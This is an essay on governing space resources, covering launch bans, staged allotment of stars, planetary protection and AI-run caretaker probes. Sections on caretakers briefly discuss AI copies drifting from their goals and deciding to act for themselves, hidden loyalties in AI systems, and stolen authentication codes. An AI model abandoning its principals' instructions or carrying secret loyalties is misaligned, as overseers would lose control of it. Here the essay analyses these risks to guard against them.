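Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that the reflection could achieve its purpose even if people managed to arrange it. He argues that removing existential risk would itself take momentous and perhaps irreversible decisions, so people may already have made the choices that matter before the reflection begins. Sustaining it would require forcing many people to give up short-term gains, probably under authoritarian institutions. He doesn't think anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum", and he questions whether a single best future exists. He also asks why people who had managed to cooperate on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

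Other critics expect moral stagnation. People learn partly by acting on their ideas and seeing what happens, and businesses or armies that misunderstand the world tend to lose. A society without such tests might reward whichever ideas spread most easily. One reader of Hanson's post feared that parasitic ideas would take over. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay in favour of waiting, argued that errors also build up in long arguments unless people check their conclusions against experience. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. That reader wanted moral reflection to go on alongside expansion.

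*Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) gives examples of what expansion might teach. Travellers would have to consider whether it is right to confine generations of people on a slow ship, what humans owe to alien life, and what rights and duties an intelligent probe would have. They might also ask whether life has a duty to spread to places without it. But the paper adds that the possibility of alien life would stimulate moral philosophy even if nobody found any, and that people will need to have thought seriously about these questions before they get very far into the galaxy. These points support preparing for expansion at least as much as they support starting it.

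The charge of stagnation applies mainly to a world that forbids most change. A ban on interstellar launches would still leave the whole Solar System for experiments in how to live, with trillions of times as much energy as people use today. Settlers could found new kinds of society there, others could watch the results, and a failure wouldn't spread to other stars. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* suggests that people also learn facts relevant to ethics over time. The theory of evolution, for example, probably helped people take animal welfare seriously. The same post warns that a long wait gives amoral people more time to seize power, a danger that would remain even if debate were lively.

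For this reason, someone mainly worried about future suffering can't rely on a reflection alone to prevent it. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, argues that if careful and compassionate thinkers end up in control, most of the terrible futures have already been avoided. He expects most suffering to come from cases where events accidentally pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get to decide. Protecting humanity so that it can reflect later does little to prevent those cases.

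### Faster and lighter versions

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that he didn't intend the long reflection as an exact plan. The essay accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years and instead proposes careful planning with the help of AI. Once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of that work might produce more progress than people could make in 1,000 years.

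The essay's main argument for pausing is historical. Settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery into space, those who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and those leaving today might take factory farming. Every past society would have made terrible mistakes, so a society that thinks it is the first exception should be suspicious. According to the essay, this doesn't depend on objective moral truth, since someone who thinks beauty is a matter of taste can still plan a garden more or less carefully. To those who doubt that reflection helps, it replies that we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already, so anyone who doesn't want more reflection before big decisions should probably want less.

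This ten-year version answers the objections about time. It loses only 0.1% of the future's value if the risk is one in 10,000 a year, and less than 2% even at today's estimated risk. A government could enforce it without having to control people's lives for centuries. But the outcome would depend on the quality of the AI's advice. Although AI can produce arguments quickly, people still need time to read them, disagree and decide whom to trust. Whoever trains the systems could also build in their own moral assumptions, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

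Others would replace a fixed period with a condition. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for any state of society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, and regards the long reflection as one possible form of it. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and many futures would remain possible. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), by a philosopher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Caleb, argues that nobody should start effectively irreversible colonisation until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. Until then, this would rule out self-replicating probes, independent colonies able to expand further, and probes carrying microbes to seed life elsewhere. Such a condition ties the length of the wait to its purpose, but opponents of settlement could keep denying that the safeguards were good enough.

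Kao suggests reflecting during the journey, since travellers between stars may have thousands or millions of years with little else to do. This avoids delaying settlement, but somebody would have to decide which places to claim before the probes left. The travellers could still change their minds about how to use a galaxy, but people left behind could no longer reach it first.

### Rules that could keep the decision open

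Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by MacAskill, lists modest legal steps that would delay large-scale settlement without requiring anyone to endorse a long reflection.

- **Consent clauses.** A new space law or treaty could make travel beyond the Solar System, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Alternatively, it could allow such trips only after inspectors had verified that their purpose was scientific.
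- **If-then limits.** Countries could agree now to restrictions that begin only when something happens, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of the Earth's.
- **Commitments that expire.** A law could lapse after, say, 20 years unless governments renewed it.

MacAskill thinks a treaty could include a consent clause without much resistance, because governments consider very rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. But governments that don't take the prospect seriously might also draft the clause carelessly. It would need to define what counts as a scientific mission, since a self-replicating probe could carry instruments and still take over a star system. It would also need a voting rule. If every country had to consent, any one of them could block settlement forever, and Hanson's problem would return.

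An if-then limit restricts nothing until it is triggered, but the trigger has to come early enough. A space economy 1% the size of the Earth's would match it after just under seven doublings. If the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's stood still, governments would have less than seven years to bring the restrictions into force. If it doubled every six months, they would have a little over three. MacAskill expects widespread settlement to happen only a few years after people realise it is coming.

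Expiry dates address the fear that the reflection will never end. In Hanson's scenario, the regime continues unless people agree to stop it, so a small group can keep it going. With an expiry date, the regime ends unless people agree to renew it, so a small group cannot prolong it but may be able to end the wait too soon. Suppose each 20-year term had a 99% chance of renewal. The restriction would have a 96% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Expiry dates therefore suit a pause of decades much better than a reflection of millennia. MacAskill also suggests measuring the term in computation done rather than in years, which would make sense if AI were doing most of the thinking.

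The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat shows that governments will sometimes cooperate on a large space project before deciding who should control it permanently. But its members could revise their arrangement because nothing they did in the first nine years was irreversible. An interim agreement about settling the stars would need to prevent launches from the first day, because early launches might leave little to negotiate.

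### If one party launches anyway

Suppose two equally powerful countries both value galaxies in proportion to their number, and neither sees any value in what the other would do with them. Each would achieve 10% of the possible value from any galaxy it settled today, and more if it reflected first. If both wait or both launch, they split the galaxies evenly. If only one launches, it gets them all. The table gives the share of the possible value that one of the countries achieves, by its own standards.

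| Value per galaxy after reflection | Both countries wait | It launches while the other waits | Both launch now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 6.25% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Both countries do better if they both wait than if they both launch. But if reflection raises a galaxy's value by only a quarter, each does even better by launching while the other waits, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If reflection more than doubles the value, a country that trusts the other to wait has no reason to break the agreement. With ten equal competitors, the value would have to increase more than tenfold, which is impossible for anyone starting from 10% of the maximum. Countries with similar values have less reason to launch first, since neither loses much if the other wins.

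Forethought discusses the same dilemma for slowing AI development, and some of its reasons for hope apply here. Leaders who are already powerful rarely want to gamble on a new world order. Spies would probably notice a rival's preparations, so countries could respond to each other's moves over many years, which makes cooperation much easier. They could also agree on shares in advance. A country that values resources even slightly less as it gains more should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large prize to an 80% chance of all of it. Alternatively, a country or coalition with a large lead could slow down without risking its position, but then everyone else would have to trust it to share.

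A launch is harder to respond to than a power station because nobody can recall the probes. A country that had waited could still overtake slow probes headed for other galaxies, but it would lose the nearest stars within years. Staying ready to overtake probes would therefore protect distant galaxies much better than the Milky Way. It would also mean that every country kept building better launchers during the reflection, which would make a sudden launch easier.

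The table assumes that a country has to choose between launching and reflecting. If it could send probes to claim the galaxies and reflect before using them, it would get all the galaxies and the full benefit of reflection. In every row, breaking the agreement would then be worth twice as much as keeping it. An agreement that only stopped countries from using galaxies would not remove this incentive. It would also have to cover claims, or settle beforehand who would own what.

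## Securing resources while leaving their use open

An agreement on claims to galaxies could still let probes leave early, if the probes took possession of each galaxy, kept others out, and waited for people on Earth to decide how to use it. This compromise is attractive because distant galaxies can only be claimed before a deadline, while using them can mostly wait.

In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill briefly describes spacecraft that could secure resources before anyone decides how to use them. Each would carry a human-level AI and microscopic robots, which would build up industry from local material and build an array of radio telescopes "in order to receive further instructions". He offers this as evidence that settlement could come soon, and doesn't recommend it as a way to keep options open. Under the consent clauses he suggests, such launches would require international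 agreement.

### How far instructions and reports can travel

A traveller leaving now at light speed could reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. The return journey counts toward the same total, so Ord puts the limit for a round trip at about 8.2 billion light years in present distance. A sphere of that radius has one-eighth of the volume of the reachable region and contains about 2 billion of its 20 billion galaxies. Neither travellers nor their signals could ever get back to Earth from beyond that distance.

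Instructions only have to go one way. Probes that keep up a constant fraction f of light speed reach f × 16.5 billion light years. A message sent s years after them reaches about 16.5 billion − s, so it can catch every probe if

s < 16.5 billion × (1 − f).

For delays of billions of years, the true limit is somewhat longer, because light crosses less of the map each year as space expands. The table includes this effect and is based on each probe reporting as soon as it arrives.

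| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies claimed | Latest message from Earth that reaches them all | Share able to send Earth a report | Share able to ask Earth a question and get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 12 billion years after launch | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 10 billion | 3.7 billion years after launch | 17% | 6% |
| 99% | 19 billion | 165 million years after launch | 13% | 4% |

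Even if the probes travelled at almost exactly the speed of light, a million years of debate would put only about 0.02% of their galaxies beyond the reach of a message. But the senders would never hear from most of the probes' galaxies, so they couldn't know whether a particular one contained life or another civilisation. They would have to write instructions for cases they had only imagined and leave the AI in each galaxy to decide which applied.

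Messages can also arrive too early. If the probes travel at 80% of light speed and Earth replies after 10,000 years, the message overtakes them 40,000 light years out. They won't have built their telescopes yet, so they would miss a single broadcast. For a message to reach a galaxy a billion light years away after the probes had landed, Earth would have to send it at least about 250 million years after the launch. The expansion of the universe also weakens the signal. A message that took 60 billion years to arrive would have wavelengths about 30 times as long and play 30 times more slowly.

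Probes that could receive transmissions in flight would avoid the first problem. Sending a second wave of spacecraft with the instructions on board would be a simpler solution to both problems. If the second wave left 10,000 years after the first and travelled at the same speed, it would miss only about two galaxies in every million.

### Whether resources gain value by waiting

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation should leave its resources unused for a very long time even if it already knows what it wants. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Older civilisations may already have claimed much of the universe and be waiting for it to cool.

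The argument rests on a fall in the energy needed to erase a bit of information, which would eventually allow up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today with the same energy. Some erasure is unavoidable because machines make errors, and correcting them erases information. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy in that era could power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

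Sandberg and colleagues expect practical limits to reduce the gain. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The universe will be that cold within a few hundred billion years, and waiting until then would give a gain of about 270 million-fold. At the coldest extreme, the heat from erasing a single bit would take about 100 quadrillion years to escape. Even the smaller gain would make early use very wasteful, and people on Earth could debate for a billion years without losing anything.

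The main objection comes from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder has to end up in the background radiation, in which case the temperature of the sky matters. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and these can absorb disorder too. For example, an engine running between a hot block and a cold block can power erasures until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends only on how far from equilibrium the blocks were at the start, not on the sky's temperature, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

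Waiting pays only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the sky. If matter with heat capacity C is R times as hot as the sky, and k is Boltzmann's constant, the number of bits it can erase is

N = C (R − 1 − ln R) / (k ln 2).

If the matter is at 300 degrees above absolute zero and the sky is at 2.7, the expression in brackets is about 105. If the civilisation waits until the sky is ten times colder, the expression is about 1,103. A civilisation that used up the temperature difference immediately would get almost nothing later, because its matter would already have cooled. Bennett and colleagues think the civilisation could avoid even this wait, as long as there is unclaimed matter to build with, by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large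 container and using it as another cold block.

Bennett and colleagues' main point seems right, though it applies to ideal machines. A civilisation that let its waste heat escape into the sky would still get less computing done by acting early. Bennett and colleagues also warn that a more realistic model of the background radiation might undermine both their argument and the one they criticise. The promise of 10³⁰ times as much computing is therefore a weak reason to delay using resources. Both sides favour claiming resources early, and Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling sky is an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is useless today.

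Their argument also makes it harder to say what holding a galaxy in reserve would mean. Stars constantly use up order by shining into a cold sky, so a probe told to preserve as much as possible might have to put them out. Bennett and colleagues hope that a civilisation that stored the universe's matter this way would keep a few stars as public art. Someone who values wild galaxies would want the probes to leave every star burning. The loss from doing so may be small, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, but the builders would have to decide before launch whether the probes should put stars out.

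### Caretakers that stay loyal

The probes would have to keep the same goal for as long as the debate lasted, and then obey its outcome. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how an AI-run institution might manage this. Digital error correction can preserve the record of a goal almost perfectly for billions of years. The institution can consult a fresh copy of the original AI, and it can also have many copies judge separately and take a majority vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be about one in two billion.

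Voting doesn't help if all the copies of an AI drift in the same direction. After a million years without word from Earth, every copy might conclude that the people there were dead and that it should decide for itself. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI may store its values as a collection of habits and intuitions, as humans seem to, so that new experiences could change them. A cautious institution could prevent any reasoning that might change the AI's values, even if that meant giving up philosophy. This would be a terrible rule for a whole civilisation, but it might suit a caretaker whose only job is to hold territory and listen for messages from Earth.

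A caretaker may also have to defend its resources. MacAskill suggests surrounding a star system with dust that would wreck fast-moving ships. He also mentions a credible threat to destroy the resources if anyone attacks. This might deter a rival who wanted the galaxy, but carrying it out would leave nothing for anyone to use. The caretaker's builders would have to decide whether they would rather destroy a galaxy than lose it to a rival.

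If only the expansion of space puts galaxies out of reach, launching 10,000 years early saves about two galaxies in every million. Waiting is then better if an early launch adds more than about two in a million to the chance that the probes ruin the resources they hold. A rival alien civilisation due to meet us in a billion years would raise that threshold to about 15 in a million. Nobody could be sure that an AI designed this century would keep the added risk below either threshold. So the case for claiming early has to rest on human rivals, or on the chance that humanity will die out before it finishes debating how to use the resources.

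That chance could matter much more than the lost galaxies. At a risk of one in a million per year, there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe prevents any instructions from being sent within 10,000 years. If the probes already carried fallback instructions that would achieve a tenth of the possible value, having the probes out there would add about 0.1% of the possible value, hundreds of times as much as the galaxies saved. Claiming early provides this insurance only if someone has written worthwhile fallback instructions beforehand.

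### An agreed sender

The probes would need a way to recognise genuine instructions. A secret code could prove who sent a message, but somebody would have to guard it for as long as the debate lasted, and a thief who used it once might gain control of billions of galaxies. Requiring several governments to sign would make theft harder, but it would also let any one of them block every decision.

The builders would also have to decide what the probes should do if no message comes. The probes could hold the resources forever, use their own judgement, give way to whoever arrives next, or carry out orders stored on board. If the risk of catastrophe were one in 10,000 per year, a 10,000-year debate would have a 63% chance of ending without a message, so the probes would probably end up following this fallback plan.

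Rivals would have good reason to distrust a country that said it was claiming the galaxies for everyone, because it would launch the same hardware as a country claiming them for itself. MacAskill thinks countries could in principle make treaties enforced by AI, if they could look inside the AI systems and verify that the systems would obey the terms. Inspectors would also have to check for secret loyalties, such as a hidden instruction to obey one leader, which he regards as a serious danger with advanced AI in general. They would have to finish before launch, because nobody could inspect the probes afterwards.

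A joint launch would be much easier to trust, and its probes could carry the same basic rules to every galaxy from the start. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity may find it far harder to agree later on banning a weapon or pausing to reflect. However, countries able to agree on a joint launch could probably also agree not to launch yet. Securing resources while leaving their use open is most useful when rivals can't be restrained, which is also when they have least reason to trust whoever sends the probes.

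### Whether choosing the sender settles the question

Launching the probes would determine who gets to decide how the resources are used. MacAskill describes a similar problem with a project that builds superintelligent AI. The people in charge might hand power back to everyone else, but that would still be their decision. The same would be true of whoever could instruct the probes. If a single dictator sent them, the launch would settle almost everything, because the dictator's values would probably determine the result.

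More would stay open if a broader group sent the caretakers. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. A fleet of caretakers would be an institution of this kind, so how open the outcome stayed would depend on how willing those people were to change their minds. There is some reason to think that choosing these people well is easier than choosing the right use for a galaxy. In discussing which values to give AI, MacAskill argues that people with a slightly wrong moral view will tend to protect it, while a slightly wrong way of thinking about morality may correct itself. If the same is true of an assembly, its founders would only need to set up a body able to find out what is valuable.

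The assembly's founders can't leave every moral question to it, because they have to answer some in order to create it. They must decide whether future people and digital minds have a say, and whether the probes should obey every genuine order. A probe that would obey an order to create vast numbers of suffering beings is dangerous. Building probes to refuse that order gives them a moral rule that nobody can revise, but this seems better because hardly anyone would ever want to give the order.

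Sandberg and colleagues suggest reducing how much depends on the sender by providing for several theories of value, especially those that are easy to satisfy. A civilisation that can't renegotiate its plan after launch has reason to do this. Someone who thinks value levels off after about one galaxy would get 99.9% of what they want from a thousand galaxies, which is one in every 20 million. The builders could set these aside permanently and let the assembly decide about the rest. Groups that value galaxies in proportion to their number are harder to satisfy, and would still have to agree on their shares, or on how to vote, before the probes left.

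## Which resource decisions need which moral questions answered first

Some moral questions have to be answered before a choice about space resources, and others can safely wait until afterwards. For example, people sending out a probe would first have to settle a few things, such as who may later give it instructions, but they would not have to settle every question in moral philosophy.

### Four tests

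To tell these questions apart, it helps to ask how much of the cosmic endowment a decision affects, whether anyone can undo it, what waiting costs, and whether a provisional rule would serve in the meantime. The tests fit into one calculation. Let s be the share of the endowment that the decision affects, and u the probability that nobody could later correct a mistake. Let m be the share of value that people would lose by acting on today's moral views instead of the views they would reach after more thought. Answering the moral question first then gains about s × u × m of the future's value. If each year of waiting loses a share c, the longest wait worth accepting is about

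d = s × u × m / c years.

Suppose a decision affects all the resources within reach, has an even chance of being permanent, and would waste a tenth of their value if people made it today. Answering the moral question behind it first gains 5% of that value in expectation. That justifies waiting up to 275 million years if delay only loses galaxies that move out of reach, but only up to about 500 years if each year also carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that ends everything.

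A provisional rule helps because people can replace it, which lowers u. The moral question affects the decision through m. If every plausible moral view recommends the same act, m is zero and the question can wait, even if people never agree on the reasons.

The calculation requires a moral judgment, because s depends on what one values. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources will measure s in stars or energy, which makes Mars less than one part in 10²⁷ of the endowment. Someone who thinks an independent origin of life is valuable in itself might give Mars a far larger share.

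### Launching probes that nobody can recall

A launch to every galaxy within range is irreversible and affects nearly the whole endowment. Whether it is a good idea depends heavily on whether extra lives add value.

People with opposing moral views can, for now, support the same ban on launching interstellar probes. Those who hold the total view lose very little by waiting and may gain a better plan. Those who fear that expansion would add suffering want the ban anyway, and those who care only about people now alive can get nearly everything they want from the Solar System. The agreement breaks down if a rival is about to launch or if extinction looks likely soon, because the total view then favours sending probes quickly.

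Even then, the senders would need to know only what the probes must never do or allow, which is narrower than a full theory of value. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI that would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. The AI would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, building anything that could destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an enormous scale, and would otherwise leave them to govern themselves. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the AI. People would delay the first launches until they had agreed on the rules, and legitimate authorities could update them later.

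Forethought admits that this is itself a lock-in, and would probably oppose it without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only these narrow rules. It is also hard to decide how many designs to use. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that protection fails everywhere. With 100 different designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but probably only in about a hundredth of the colonies. Using many designs is therefore better for preventing cruelty, which affects only the colony where it happens, but much worse for preventing the use of a weapon that could let one colony destroy all the others.

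The prohibitions are also hard to write. *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the arrival of superintelligent AI goes unusually well, comes with a supplement on governing space. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes it as saying that defining even the limits of bans on torture and slavery might take serious thought by an advanced AI. One unsolved problem is what counts as a negative experience, and a ban on torture can't protect digital minds unless someone has decided which of them can suffer.

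*Carving up the future* suggests starting with outcomes that nearly everyone would rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever, a stagnant monoculture everywhere, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. This seems a good way to begin, although the essay notes that some items may be less obvious than they look. Some people might find a society that others call a "stagnant monoculture" peaceful, for example.

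### Choosing the rule that allots star systems

An allotment rule could also affect nearly everything. If star systems are easy to defend, owners may keep them for as long as they like, so a mistake would be hard to correct. The moral question is how to divide shares, which people disagree about much more than delay. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill asks whether past and future generations and digital people should get shares, what to do about people who don't want distant stars, and how much should belong to individuals rather than groups, but he says he has no good answers.

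The effect of giving everyone an equal share of the stars depends heavily on whether copies of a person count separately. With 10 billion humans, each would get a ten-billionth. If one of them made a trillion copies of themselves and each copy counted, the copies would get 99%. A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raised this problem, and the writer proposed counting all the copies as one entity. That is also a moral judgement, since after a thousand years of separate lives the copies might reasonably object to sharing one vote.

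A provisional rule could allot a little now and the rest later. The essay suggests dividing the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each further 1,000 to a later contest or civic process. The first round would cover roughly ten million stars, at most one part in 100 trillion of those within reach, so s would be tiny. But there would be about 16.5 million rounds, and at one per century, the farthest quarter of the galaxies would move out of reach before their turn came.

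The *AI 2040* supplement considers a similar plan, with a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. If the dates kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would wait for 10 billion years, by which time about four-fifths of the galaxies would be out of reach. A schedule that finished within a million years would lose only about 0.02% of them.

If people expect the stars to be divided according to what they own when superintelligent AI arrives, they have reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to fight any safety measure that slows them down. Staged allotment also weakens this incentive, because it leaves most of the stars to be allotted later. But it works only if nobody can take the unallotted stars in the meantime, so it depends on a ban on launches.

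*Contra AI 2040* also proposes forbidding people to sell their shares. It cites Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. But a permanent ban would prevent trades between people with different values, which could repair an unfair initial distribution. The waiting period discussed in the supplement seems better, because people could still trade once they had some idea what a galaxy was worth.

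Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures proposes another compromise, reported in Miller's *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (2024). He would reserve the Solar System for current humans and most of the rest of the universe for procedures that can adapt as values change. This would set aside almost none of the universe's stars for current humans. But the energy for the first launches is in the Solar System, so its owners could decide what happened to the rest unless something stopped them.

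### Letting one actor take most of the Sun's light

The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars, so it matters mainly because whoever held most of its light could probably overrule everyone else. Future people and digital minds would then live under that party's rule without having had any say. A country that allowed this would be assuming either that these people and minds have no claim to a fair position or that the ruling party would respect their claims.

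Most moral views favor preventing one country from taking nearly all the sun's energy, whatever they imply about digital minds. The main exception is the view of an actor that values resources in proportion to their quantity and expects to win a contest for them. If five equal powers compete for all the sunlight, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which a power with these values considers exactly as good as a guaranteed fifth. Any waste or danger in the contest makes sharing better, but a power that thinks its chance is one in two will want to compete. Some people might also want a single power in control to prevent a disaster such as vacuum decay, although an agreed system of inspection could do that without giving one country nearly all the energy.

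Waiting would sacrifice little here because industry on Earth still has much room to grow. Suppose countries agreed that none would collect more than a billionth of the Sun's output until they had settled who should have the rest. Each could still use about 22,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. With that much power, Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered launch to every galaxy in range would take about 680,000 years, instead of six hours with the Sun's full output. But a single 15-tonne probe to a nearby star would need only about four hours of that power, so the cap could only supplement a launch ban.

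### Burning stellar fuel or storing it

People could let the stars shine, capture their light, or one day take them apart and save the fuel for later. Which is best depends on whether value grows in proportion to resources, because if it doesn't, nearly all the fuel is spare.

The choice affects every star, and nobody can recover escaped starlight. But delaying it for a year wastes only about one part in 70 billion of the energy that stars will ever radiate. Wrongly letting them shine for 1,000 years would lose one part in 70 million. The mistaken launch in the earlier example, which wasted an expected 5% of everything, would be about 3.5 million times worse.

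*Contra AI 2040* gives a more personal reason to care about fuel. Extra mansions soon stop adding to a person's happiness, but extra years of life may keep adding to it, and someone with the energy of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with the energy of one. If a person's fuel would support a trillion years of life, wasting one part in 70 billion would shorten that life by 14 years. Few people would risk a badly planned settlement to avoid that loss.

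On nearly any view, people can use the starlight they need and leave the rest of the question open. Putting out stars would be unwise, since that might destroy living planets around them. The clear exception is a race in which competitors burn whole stars to launch faster. Forethought thinks the potential waste is quite unclear, because nobody knows how quickly anyone could extract a star's energy, but in the worst case it would be large. A ban on such races would benefit people who value every star and do little harm to those who don't.

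### Altering places that have or could have life

Countries already have provisional rules for other worlds that might have life. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires them to explore in a way that avoids "harmful contamination". The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a voluntary standard for avoiding it. COSPAR (2026) sorts missions by what their destination could teach us about the origin of life and by whether they land there.

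The standard's stated aims are to avoid compromising the study of how life began and to protect the Earth from material that spacecraft bring back. Neither aim requires anyone to believe that a Martian microbe matters in itself. The protection is also temporary, lasting 50 years from each spacecraft's launch for Mars and until about the year 3000 for icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa.

The best-known number in this field didn't come from ethics either. It is a limit from the 1960s, under which a mission may have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of introducing life that could survive and multiply. In September 2026 Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, ordered the agency to return to it. In his order, reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), he explains that COSPAR chose the figure because of what dry-heat sterilisation could then achieve.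 He wants NASA to rely less on detailed cleaning rules and more on models of how microbes escape, travel and survive, and hopes to lower the limit later. Missions that search for life will keep the existing requirements. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that COSPAR's panel has backed a similar option for Mars, with the same limit, and sent it to COSPAR's bureau for final approval.

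The limit applies to each mission separately, so the total risk grows with the number of missions. A hundred missions at the limit would together have a 1% chance of contaminating Mars. Ten thousand would have a 63% chance, and a much larger space industry might send that many within decades. A limit on the total risk would be a better provisional rule.

Following these rules costs fairly little. *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (בליזובסקי, 2026) reports that the European Space Agency puts the cost at up to about 5% of its Rosalind Franklin mission to land a rover on Mars, and under 1% for an orbiter. Whether microbes matter in themselves or only as evidence can stay unsettled for now, because people who hold either view can support the rules. Neither group wants to contaminate Mars before anyone has looked properly.

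Whether Martian life matters for its own sake or only for science needs an answer before people arrive on Mars, or soon after. COSPAR insists that countries should not relax planetary protection goals for crewed missions, but accepts that a crew on the surface can't do everything inside closed systems. Cowing (2026), in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*, reports that spores spreading from a lander are unlikely to spoil later tests for life. That is reassuring for scientists, but somebody who cares about the organisms themselves also needs to know whether Earth microbes could take hold somewhere wetter and warmer. If scientists found life on Mars, a person who valued it only for science might be satisfied with samples and careful records, while a person who valued it for its own sake might want to keep people off the planet.

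Before using the resources around other stars, we would need to decide what we owe to other civilisations, including any that might evolve later. Most probes could not get advice from Earth, so they would have to carry rules for contact from the start. A cautious rule would be to leave alone any star system with signs of life. If one system in a thousand had such signs, this would set aside only 0.1% of the resources, and people could decide later to use those too. We would give up much more under this rule if life were common, or if another civilisation wanted the same galaxy.

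80,000 Hours gives the smaller example of sending powerful radio messages to other civilisations. Nobody can recall a message after sending it, and we would lose almost nothing by waiting, so 80,000 Hours suggests more collective thought before anyone sends one.

### The results together

| Decision | Share of the endowment affected | Can anyone undo it? | Loss from a year's wait | Provisional rule | Moral question | Same act on every plausible answer? |
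|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching probes | Nearly all | No | One part in 5.5 billion, plus any danger while waiting | Temporary ban | Do extra lives add value? | Yes, until a rival or disaster forces a choice |
| Allotting star systems | Nearly all | Hardly, once owners can defend them | The same, if launches wait for the rule | Allot a small part first | How should people divide shares? | Only on not allotting everything now |
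| One actor taking most of the Sun's light | One star, but also the energy for launches | Hardly | Little while Earth has room to grow | Cap on each actor's share | What do we owe to future and digital minds? | Yes, except for a likely winner |
| Burning or storing stellar fuel | All stars, very slowly | Not for fuel already burnt | One part in 70 billion | Let stars shine, ban wasteful races | Does value grow in proportion to resources? | Yes, for a very long time |
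| Altering places with life | Tiny for Mars, unknown elsewhere | No | Up to 5% of a Mars lander's cost | Present contamination rules, and leaving living systems alone | What do we owe to other life and civilisations? | Yes, until crews land or scientists find life |

### What to settle first

Judged by the amount of resources at stake, launches to other stars and allotment are the most important decisions, and Mars hardly matters. But crews may land on Mars before anyone can collect much of the Sun's light, and both will probably happen before a launch to other stars. Planetary protection also costs little and people are already working on it, so governments can address it without delaying larger decisions.

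Among the larger decisions, the launch ban and the cap on sunlight should come first. Countries should negotiate them together, because a ban alone would leave one actor free to become too strong for anyone to restrain, and a cap alone would still allow a few probes to leave. Neither needs much agreement about ethics, so neither has to wait until the moral questions are settled.

The first moral question to work on should be which minds count, although the debate about astronomical waste has mostly been about whether extra lives add value. Deciding which minds count affects who gets a share of the stars, who can vote on changing the rules, and which experiences a probe must prevent. People who disagree about extra lives can often divide the galaxies or trade, but a mind without legal standing has nothing to trade and no way to object to being left out.

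MacAskill gives some reason to work on allotment first instead, because he thinks lock-in is much more likely for space resources than for digital rights. But any allotment rule needs a list of recipients, and that list will either include or exclude digital minds. He also expects that almost all beings will eventually be digital, and that companies will train AI systems not to ask for rights so that the companies can keep owning them. If so, waiting for digital minds to ask for rights would be a poor plan.

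Rules for dividing shares should come next, followed by rules for meeting other life, which have to be ready by the first launch. The question of how much extra lives are worth can also wait until then. Before lifting the launch ban, though, people would have to settle whether a ban on extreme suffering was strong enough, because someone who thinks settlement would do more harm than good can't be satisfied with half the galaxies while the other half fill with suffering. The question of whether to store stellar fuel can come last.

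### Whether anyone can tell what will last

All of this assumes that some choices will persist, and it is hard to predict which ones. *Carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. Brazilians still speak Portuguese as a result, but Brazil now reaches far west of that line, and both empires are gone. The division had lasting effects, though probably not the ones the negotiators were bargaining over.

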